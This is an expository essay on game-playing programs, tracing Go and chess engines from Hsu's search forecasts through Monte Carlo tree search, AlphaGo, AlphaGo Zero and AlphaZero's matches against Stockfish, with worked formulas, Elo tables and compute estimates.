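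Hsu proposed shrinking the Go search tree with null-move pruning. The program imagines that one side passes, so the opponent moves twice in a row. If the passing side still has a good position after a shallow search, the program assumes that the line is good for that side and stops searching it. Hsu estimated that repeated null-move pruning, combined with alpha-beta, reduces the effective number of moves per position to about the fourth root of the actual number. For 250 moves that is about 4, compared with about 6 for chess with alpha-beta alone. By this estimate, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies in Go, which would remove the depth problem.

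Evaluation would still take a lot of computation. Hsu wanted the program to store the result of each local fight and reuse it until something nearby changed. He thought it "conceivable" that this would reduce the total work of evaluating a leaf to between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. He expected faster hardware to handle that work, with a factor of 100 from a better chip, another 100 from running 480 of them together, and another 100 from ten years of progress in chip manufacturing. Together, these gains would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough to cover even the upper estimate.

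The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the word "conceivable". Null-move pruning also needs a reliable evaluation, because the program has to determine whether a position is still good after the pass.

### Random games in place of an evaluation

Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) proposed avoiding this problem by judging each move on the average result of many random games, now called playouts, played from the resulting position to the end. A finished game is easy to score because play has already settled which groups live or die. If Black wins 73% of the playouts after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. According to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, nobody took Brügmann's program seriously at first.

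Random players make terrible moves, so the averages can be misleading. In the example of the twelve stones, random players take the crucial middle point for Black about as often as for White. Plain playouts therefore give the group roughly even odds of survival, even when it is White's turn and any competent player would save it.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Coulom introduced in 2006, reduces such errors by remembering which moves have done well. It repeats four steps, thousands of times or more, before each real move:

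1. Selection. The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the stored tree, favouring those with good results so far.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. Playout. It plays random moves for both sides from there to the end of the game.
4. Backup. It adds the result to the record of every stored position it passed through.

After enough repetitions, White's saving move in the ring has a better record than the alternatives, so the program chooses it more often and the estimate for the whole position improves. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits or the most wins rather than the one with the highest win percentage, because a high percentage from ten playouts may be luck.

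Selection has to balance two needs. The program should concentrate on promising moves, but it must also retry moves that may have been unlucky. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a solution from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler must discover which machine pays best while losing as little as possible. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the move with the highest value of

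W/N + c √(ln t / N)

where N is the number of playouts that have tried the move, W is the number of those that the player to move won, t is the number of playouts through the position, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 playouts have passed through a position. Move A has won 60 out of 80, and move B has won 10 out of 20. A scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries A again. If A loses that playout, its score drops just below B's, and the program tries B next. The second term keeps growing slowly for a neglected move, so the program never discards a move for good, a safeguard the early selective chess programs lacked.

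UCT values a position by averaging the results of its playouts, whereas minimax uses the value of the best reply. As the playouts concentrate on the best reply, the average approaches the minimax value. In Coulom's tests on the 9 × 9 board, the average had a typical error of about 6 points after 128 playouts. Taking the best move's value gave an error of about 42, because the move that looked best had usually just had the luckiest playouts. After 262,144 playouts, the best move's value was slightly more accurate than the average. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used a blend that shifted from the average to the best move's value as the number of playouts grew.

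Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows. In their tests on small artificial game trees, UCT needed about as many leaves as alpha-beta to find the right move reliably. Its advantage in Go was that it gives useful estimates long before it has searched the whole tree, without a hand-written evaluation function. It does not escape the tree's exponential growth.

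These estimates take a lot of computation. Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, give a figure of about 10,000 playouts for estimating a winning rate to within one percentage point, and halving the error takes four times as many. At 300 moves per playout, 10,000 playouts pass through three million positions, more than Hsu's upper estimate for evaluating a leaf exactly. But with playouts, a faster computer can evaluate positions better, and nobody has to write down what makes a group safe.

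### From nine handicap stones to four

In Coulom's first tests on the 9 × 9 board, Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go, an established program, with four minutes per game, and 36% with sixteen minutes. Each figure comes from only 100 games, so the difference is at best weak evidence that extra time helped. Crazy Stone lost mainly because some tactics were too deep for it, and it won by playing better across the whole board. Coulom doubted that this kind of whole-board search would be reasonable at 19 × 19.

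MoGo, a program by a French team, won a full-board tournament the following year. Games against professionals then gave a rough measure of progress:

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 | Won |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori | 8 and 7 | Won both |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 7 | Won |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori | 6 | Won |
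| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 5 and 4 | Won both |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 | Won |
| 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio | 4 | Lost |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 | Won |
| 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto | 4 | Lost |
| 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 | Won |

The results up to 2010 come from *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the 2012 results from the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012), and the later ones from a list kept by CWI, a Dutch research institute. Cho also won a three-stone handicap game in 2015. CWI lists his opponent as Crazy Stone, but the American Go E-Journal reports that it was Zen.

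These are only a few individual games, but server ratings show a similar trend. Zen had reached 4 dan by the early 2010s, about nine ranks above the best programs of the older type, but in 2015 it was still only 5 or 6 dan. Programs had progressed further on the small board, where in 2009 one called Fuego beat Zhou, one of the world's top players, without a handicap.

Faster hardware accounts for only part of the improvement. MoGo used 800 cores of a supercomputer to win with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, while Zen won with four stones in 2012 on a cluster of four PCs. The programs had also acquired some judgment. MoGo's developers used records of expert games to estimate which moves a strong player would choose, and gave those moves imaginary wins at the start of the search. Crazy Stone automatically generated about 30,000 local patterns and used them to guide its playouts and narrow its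 search tree.

Better playouts did not always produce a better program. If the playout moves became too predictable, the program made the same mistakes in every simulation, so averaging no longer cancelled them out. More elaborate playouts also ran more slowly, so Go programmers faced the same trade-off between speed and knowledge as programmers of ordinary chess engines.

Crazy Stone's win over Yoda shows how differently these programs valued positions. The University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014* records that the program led by ten points near the end, lost seven of those points by playing inside its own territory, and won by 2.5. A program that counts only wins and losses gains nothing by protecting a large lead.

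### What came true of the forecast

In 2014, Schaeffer and his colleagues still rated full-board programs as strong amateurs and noted that progress had slowed. Hsu's deadline was three years away and looked doubtful.

He was right about the date. In January 2016, Quartz's *Google’s AI just cracked the game that supposedly no computer could beat* reported that AlphaGo, a program by the Google company DeepMind, had beaten a professional. AlphaGo went on to defeat one of the world's best players that March. It kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and judge positions, instead of using a million-fold faster version of Deep Blue's search as he had predicted.

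## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's neural networks are large formulas with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer tunes on millions of examples. DeepMind rated both AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, with and without search, so the ratings show how much looking ahead added to each program's judgment.

### Training the networks

AlphaGo uses two kinds of network, both of which take a position as input. The policy network returns a probability for every legal move, and the value network returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the policy network narrows the search to the most probable moves, and the value network shortens it by estimating the winner before the game ends.

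*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. The first used about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. At each position, the training procedure adjusted the policy network's weights to make the human's move more probable. After training, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's in 57% of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group.

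The second stage trained a copy of this network to win games instead of imitating people. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, the training procedure made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. After a day of training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

The third stage produced the value network. The team first trained it on the results of the human games, but it memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the data contained far fewer independent examples than positions. The team then had the policy networks play more than 30 million new games and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close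 to the 0.226 on the training positions.

A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from the position with the second-stage policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation. It needed so little computation because the computer had already played 30 million such games during training.

### How the networks steer the search

Before each real move, AlphaGo runs many simulations through a stored tree, as earlier Monte Carlo programs did. At every position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

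Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, T is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability and have been tried in few simulations.

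Suppose c is 1, 100 simulations have passed through a position, and two untried moves have equal Q but policy probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02. Their bonuses are 0.50 × 10 = 5.0 and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the search tries the first move. Each visit to that move lowers its bonus. If the Q values stay equal, the search does not try the second move until the first has had 24 visits, when the bonuses become equal because 0.50/25 = 0.02.

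The UCT rule used in earlier programs treats all untried moves alike, so it would spend about its first 250 visits trying every legal move once. AlphaGo's rule can delay trying unpromising moves, though like UCT it never permanently discards them. In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo used a constant of 5, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes as heavily favouring exploration.

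When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a single playout, in which a simple pattern-based policy chooses the moves for both sides. This policy matches the human player's move only 24% of the time, but it takes two microseconds per move. If the value network gives +0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, the combined evaluation is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. The program uses this number to update Q along the path and, when time runs out, plays the move with the most visits.

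The search worked better with the first-stage policy network, which imitates people, than with the second-stage one, although the second was clearly the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas the second network had learned to favor a single best move. A search needs a good shortlist, which the network with the best first choice doesn't necessarily provide. Testing a network without search can therefore be misleading about how useful it is in a search.

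More accurate predictions also take longer to compute. The 57% figure comes from a larger network that averages its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. Without search, it won 69% of its games against the policy network that AlphaGo used, which was about 55% accurate. But it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and when each network guided AlphaGo's search, the more accurate one won only 5% of the games. Without the averaging, the larger network took only 7 milliseconds and beat AlphaGo's network both ways, winning 67% of its games without search and 55% with it.

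### What each part contributed

To test learned judgment on its own, Silver and colleagues played the second-stage policy network, without search, against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move and played at about amateur 2 dan. The network picked each move at random, weighted by its own probabilities, and won 85% of the games. The best previous network, trained only by imitation, had won 11% against Pachi.

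However, Pachi was much weaker than the best search programs of the time. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's first-stage network, also playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move, but only 8% against Crazy Stone.

The same tournament included versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed, each with five seconds per move on one machine. Their Elo ratings were:

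| How the program evaluates positions | With the policy network | Without the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Playouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| No search | 1,517 | – |

In the versions without the policy network, simple stone patterns guided the search instead. Crazy Stone, the strongest program from outside DeepMind, rated 1,929.

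With its policy network, AlphaGo rated 474 points higher when it combined both evaluations than when it used playouts alone, and 713 points higher than when it used the value network alone. The two methods probably make different mistakes. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network approximates the results of games between strong players, which would take too long to play out, while playouts give exact results for games between weak players.

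The policy network added more to AlphaGo's strength than any other single part. It added 959 Elo points to a search that used only playouts, 522 to one that used only the value network, and 813 to one that used both. Better judgment about which moves to examine could evidently make a search program much stronger.

The team also varied the amount of search while keeping the networks the same. More computing power kept improving AlphaGo's play, but with diminishing returns. With two seconds per move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,203 when it ran one simulation at a time and 2,890 when it ran 40 in parallel. Going from one to two added 190 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. The largest version, which ran on many machines with 35 times as many graphics processors (GPUs), gained another 278 points.

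### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Professionals had been giving these programs about the same handicap a few years earlier.

In October 2015, Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, lost all five games of a formal match to a version of AlphaGo that ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five informal games with much shorter time limits, and Fan won two. The difference between the formal and informal results could be chance, since there were so few games.

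An improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won 4–1 or better about 19% of the time, so the match alone is fairly weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger. A later version, AlphaGo Master, removed most of the doubt by winning all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The match's most famous move was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If the policy network gave it the same probability, the selection rule would have sent about 5,000 simulations to an equally valued move of probability 0.50 before trying move 37 once. Move 37 must then have collected its visits through good evaluations, so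 the search results outweighed the judgment AlphaGo had learned from people.

Lee won only the fourth game, with a surprising move of his own, move 78. According to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, named that move and AlphaGo's move 37 as the two defining moments of the match.

### Counting positions against Deep Blue

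Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. They say AlphaGo compensated by using its policy network to select positions more intelligently and its value network to evaluate them more precisely.

This count leaves out most of the positions AlphaGo passed through, because each playout ran through hundreds of positions and AlphaGo scored only the last one. The fast policy could run about 1,000 playouts a second on one processor thread. At that rate on all 1,202 processors, with 300 moves per playout, AlphaGo would have passed through about 360 million positions a second, nearly three times Deep Blue's average. The real figure was probably lower, since one master machine had to start every simulation. AlphaGo needed far fewer evaluations than Deep Blue, but it still depended on a lot of fast computation.

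AlphaGo Zero is easier to compare with Deep Blue because it uses no playouts. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 a second, and each simulation added at most one new position. Deep Blue averaged more than 30,000 times as many positions per second.

### A loop of search and training

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It has a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The network starts with random weights and improves through a repeated loop:

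1. The program plays thousands of games against itself. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which the current network guides through the same selection rule as in AlphaGo.
2. For every position, it records what share of the visits each possible move received. When the game ends, it also records who won.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the visit shares, and its estimate of the result closer to the actual result.
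4. The new network plays 400 test games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

In the third step, the procedure reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where v is the network's estimate and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of visits it received in the search. The first term is smallest when the estimate is right, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large, which helps to prevent memorisation.

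Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.02, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and gives it 1,000 of the 1,600 visits. The move's visit share is 0.625, so training raises its probability in this position and in similar ones. The next time such a position comes up, the search examines the move early and can use the visits it saves to look further ahead.

The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network guiding it would choose alone. At first, the network's outputs are meaningless, and the only reliable information is the results of finished games, which the program can score by the rules. From these results, the network can learn to recognise positions that are nearly won. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those estimates, so accurate judgment can spread backwards from the end of the game. Google DeepMind (2017)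 describes AlphaGo Zero as becoming its own teacher, although the rules of Go supply the result of every game.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At three hours, its games looked like a beginner's, with both sides greedily capturing stones. At 19 hours, they showed the basics of life and death, which programmers had tried and failed to write into evaluation rules by hand. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match, using four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) against its opponent's 48.

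For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. It matched professionals' moves 54% of the time, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but a player based on it was much weaker. AlphaGo Zero beat that player within its first 24 hours of training.

The method does not depend on DeepMind's exact design. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presents a similar loop, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) lists several replications of AlphaGo Zero, including the open-source programs Leela Zero and KataGo. The test games in the fourth step also proved unnecessary. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped them in AlphaZero, which won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, as reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

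### Judgment as stored search

A second, longer run trained a larger network on 29 million games over 40 days. If the games averaged 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, the program ran about nine trillion simulations. Deep Blue could have examined nine trillion positions in less than a day, but with far less computation per position. When the trained network chooses a move without searching, it uses what it learned from these earlier searches.

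The team trained AlphaGo Zero's larger network, which has roughly 46 million weights, on more than six billion sampled positions, so the network has far too little room to store a search result for each one. It has to learn regularities that also hold in positions no search has examined. Its judgment is therefore partly a compressed record of search results and partly a generalisation from them.

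Searching longer before each training move produces better examples, but fewer of them. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this trade-off by training AlphaZero on the 9 × 9 board with a fixed amount of computation. It compared six settings from 2 to 64 simulations per move, and learning was most efficient at about 8. Another training method, KLENT, reached a much higher level with the same amount of computation. Long searches are therefore not always the best way to produce judgment, at least on a small board with limited computation.

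### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

After the 40-day run, the team held a tournament with five seconds per move. One entrant was AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which simply played the move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Best-known result | Hardware in the tournament | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
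| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | – | – | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. By the Elo formula, the raw network would score about one point in every 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could measure such a gap directly, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. Silver and colleagues warn that games among versions of AlphaGo tend to give unrealistically high ratings. They included the matches against Fan and Lee to tie the scale to human play, but only the two older versions played in those matches. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, though it is clearly very large.

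AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves its search chose, but after 40 days of training it was still far weaker than the search. One reason is that the network must choose a move in a single pass, while the search can examine thousands of positions that could follow from the current one.

### What the ratings mean for the three possibilities

AlphaGo Zero relied on both search and learned judgment for its top-level play. Without search, it fell from far above AlphaGo Lee to slightly below AlphaGo Fan. The AlphaGo Zero team also tested the effect of better judgment by training networks of different designs on the same games and combining each with the same search method. A deeper type of network improved play by over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from faster computation, because the program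 had only one network to run.

It is still plausible that judgment alone is a separate route to professional play, though not to the very top. The raw network's rating of 3,055 is above the 2,908 that Fan Hui held when the AlphaGo team set its scale, but the comparison is indirect because the network played no humans in the tournament. The network also learned its judgment through trillions of simulations, so this route still depended on search.

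The ratings also show that better judgment can replace a lot of search during play. AlphaGo Zero's raw network evaluated only one position per move, yet it was rated just 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs. This result is consistent with judgment and search being either substitutes or complements.

The two sets of tests provide the four ratings needed to check roughly whether search and judgment are complements, and both rating scales use the same older programs as reference points. AlphaGo's policy network rated 1,517 without search. With search, the program reached 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many, a gain of 1,373 or 1,623 points. AlphaGo Zero's much better network gained 2,130 points from search on only four TPUs. Search therefore added more to the program with better judgment, as expected if the two are complements.

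This is weaker evidence than it looks, even apart from the doubts about the rating scale. AlphaGo Zero's network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result, but the raw player used only the probabilities. AlphaGo's raw policy network likewise played without the value network. Turning on the search therefore gave both programs estimates of the result as well as the ability to look ahead. AlphaGo Zero may have gained more partly because its estimates were better. A player that compared those estimates after each legal move, without looking any further, might have closed some of the gap.

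## AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its chess opponent was Stockfish 8, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero never played Deep Blue, but Stockfish 8 can stand in for it in a comparison of fast search with learned judgment. Stockfish 8 and Deep Blue differed a lot, but both combined a fast alpha-beta search with a human-written evaluation function.

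### Stockfish 8 as a stand-in

In its longest match against AlphaZero, Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, roughly half of Deep Blue's average, but Stockfish was a far stronger player than Deep Blue. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, noted that even a chess app on a phone could by then be stronger than Deep Blue. A reader commenting on a report by ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, put Stockfish's rating at about 3400, compared with Deep Blue's performance of about 2875 in 1997. This gap of more than 500 points is only a rough guide, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

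Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish worked. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and its programmers had set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. Stockfish searched forcing lines more deeply, searched moves that seemed unpromising less deeply, and skipped moves that could not change the score enough to matter. It also kept a large table of positions it had already searched, to reuse the results when a different order of moves led to the same position.

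ChessBase estimated that making Stockfish 900 times slower would make its search about eight moves shallower. If those moves are plies, each extra ply multiplied its work by only about 2.3, compared with about 6 for full-width alpha-beta search. By 2017, then, Stockfish, the strongest descendant of brute-force chess engines, was highly selective and used a lot of judgment to decide what to skip.

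### A Go program learns chess

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but kept the design and almost all the settings the same. Chess suits this kind of network less well than Go does, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Because many chess games end in draws, AlphaZero estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess but no opening book or endgame tables.

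Past experience suggested that AlphaZero's combination of Monte Carlo tree search and a neural network would not work in chess. Chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Other programmers had put neural networks inside an alpha-beta search, but the networks were too slow to compete with handwritten evaluation functions. One such program, Giraffe, reached roughly the level of an international master. Matthew Lai, who wrote it, later joined the AlphaZero team.

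Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's neural network and Monte Carlo tree search worked well together because each made up for a weakness in the other. A neural network can represent subtler ideas than a weighted sum, but it sometimes makes large mistakes. Minimax passes the largest of these up to the root, much as it favoured the luckiest playouts in Coulom's Go tests, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the mistakes tend to cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. Later versions of Stockfish also used a neural network successfully with alpha-beta search.

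AlphaZero's search can also lead it away from the move it first favored. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues show its search of one position from a game against Stockfish after 100 simulations and at each tenfold increase up to a million. AlphaZero considers advancing one pawn but eventually advances the pawn next to it. At 60,000 positions a second, a million simulations take about 17 seconds.

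### The match of 2017

DeepMind published the first results of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish in December 2017. In 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with the white pieces and 3 of its 50 with black. Its overall score of 64% corresponds to a rating lead of about 100 points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

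DeepMind also ran 1,200 games from 12 openings popular with human players. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61%. It outscored Stockfish in all 12 openings, but the 24 losses suggest that it went unbeaten in the main match partly because it could choose its own openings.

Computer-chess enthusiasts complained that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) recounts their three main objections to the set-up. A fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time on easy moves for hard ones. Its table of stored positions had only 1 GB of memory, and a ChessBase reader used a formula by a rival engine's author to calculate that it should have had about 42 GB. Stockfish also ran on an unusual number of processor threads.

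Other readers objected that Stockfish had no opening book, while AlphaZero had in effect learned its own openings during training. Stockfish 8 was also about a year old by then, and AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use.

### The match of 2018

A year later, Silver and colleagues answered most of these complaints in a *Science* paper that reported a new match of 1,000 games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, the match used the same Stockfish configuration as the 2016 TCEC final.

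| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44, each on its own core |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
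| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Rating lead | About 100 | About 52 |

The drop in AlphaZero's speed puzzled some people. Lai explained in *Alphazero news* (2018), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, that the first figure probably came from only the starting position, while the second was an average over all the moves in the games.

Stockfish could now manage its own time and look up perfect play in endgames with up to six pieces. AlphaZero managed its time more crudely, spending a twentieth of what remained on each move. AlphaZero's rating lead was about half as large as in 2017, which suggests that the complaints were partly justified. The longer games probably also reduced the lead, because extra thinking time helps both sides avoid losing. But chance cannot explain a result of 155 wins to 6. If the games were independent, the true lead was very likely between about 44 and 60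 rating points.

The team then tested AlphaZero against stronger versions of Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports virtually the same results against the newest development version, from January 2018. A version with a strong opening book did better and won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black, but AlphaZero still won the match. Because the book always gave the same moves, the team added some randomness to AlphaZero's openings to avoid repeated games, which led to some extra losses for AlphaZero. AlphaZero also won a match that started from the TCEC's opening positions, though both engines lost more games because many of those positions favour one side.

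### Winning with less time

Silver and colleagues also cut AlphaZero's thinking time while Stockfish kept the full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, although it examined only about a ten-thousandth as many positions, but it lost with a thirtieth of the time. The two engines must therefore have been about equal when AlphaZero examined between 2,000 and 6,000 positions for every 60 million that Stockfish examined.

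The shogi results were even more lopsided. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program that used alpha-beta search and examined 25 million positions a second. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero examined about one position for every 40,000 of Elmo's and still won 46% of the games. Shogi produces few draws, so this match was nearly even.

These matches show that AlphaZero's judgment could make up for searching far fewer positions. They do not show whether search and judgment are substitutes or complements, because that depends on how much each engine gains from extra time. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues rated both engines at a range of thinking times and found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish as the time increased. This is some evidence that the two are complements, meaning that better judgment makes search more valuable. But the engines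 also used different search methods, and AlphaZero's may simply make better use of long searches. The main text of the 2018 paper no longer claims that AlphaZero gains more from extra time. It still questions the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess, but on the basis of AlphaZero's overall strength.

### The remaining objections

DeepMind ran all the matches itself and never released the program or its trained networks, so outsiders could not repeat the matches under their own conditions. When forum members asked for a release, Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems for one to be worth the work, and that the published pseudocode contained everything needed to replicate the method. DeepMind did release 210 of the chess games, which let outsiders study how AlphaZero played, but none of the games against the version of Stockfish with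 an opening book.

Stockfish 10 had already come out when the paper appeared, and McGourty thought that version might have done better. The match shows that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of early 2018, but it provides little evidence about the limits of handwritten evaluation.

The hardware dispute is harder to settle. Silver and colleagues replied that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. Stockfish used 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 cores. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) add in *AlphaZero* that one of these TPUs runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card sold to the public. By that comparison, AlphaZero's hardware was equivalent to a powerful workstation.

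AlphaZero also won time-odds matches in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This is much like running on a machine a tenth as fast, so AlphaZero would presumably have won on that slower machine as well. Hardware could have decided the match only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

### Counting arithmetic

ChessBase's first report said that Stockfish's computer was "running nearly 900 times faster" than AlphaZero's. A reader objected that this badly misrepresented the machines, since AlphaZero's chips could do far more calculations per second. The report had compared the number of positions searched per second, and Stockfish searched more even though its hardware could do less arithmetic.

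Hsu estimates that processing one position in Deep Blue was equivalent to executing up to 40,000 ordinary instructions. He gives the whole machine's speed as 200 million positions a second, which is equivalent to up to 8 × 10¹² instructions a second.

AlphaZero's figure follows from the size of its network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, most of the network consists of 19 blocks with two layers each, or 38 layers. Every layer calculates 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. Each number is a weighted sum of 2,304 inputs, because it draws on 256 numbers from the square itself and from each of the eight squares around it. One layer therefore needs

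64 × 256 × 2,304 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁷ multiplications

and 38 layers need about 1.4 × 10⁹. Each multiplication comes with an addition, which doubles the total to about 2.9 × 10⁹ operations. The input and output layers add a few per cent, for a total of roughly three billion operations per position. At 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

The estimate for Stockfish is looser. Its 44 cores each ran at 2.2 billion cycles a second, so it had about 1,600 cycles for each position. If a core completes one to four instructions per cycle, Stockfish executed 1 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹¹ instructions a second.

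| | Positions per second | Operations per position | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Up to 40,000 | 8 × 10¹² |
| Stockfish 8, 2018 match | 60 million | 1,600–6,500 | 1–4 × 10¹¹ |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | 60,000 | About 3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

AlphaZero examined over 3,000 times fewer positions a second than Deep Blue but did about 20 times as much arithmetic. It did somewhere between 450 and 1,800 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish.

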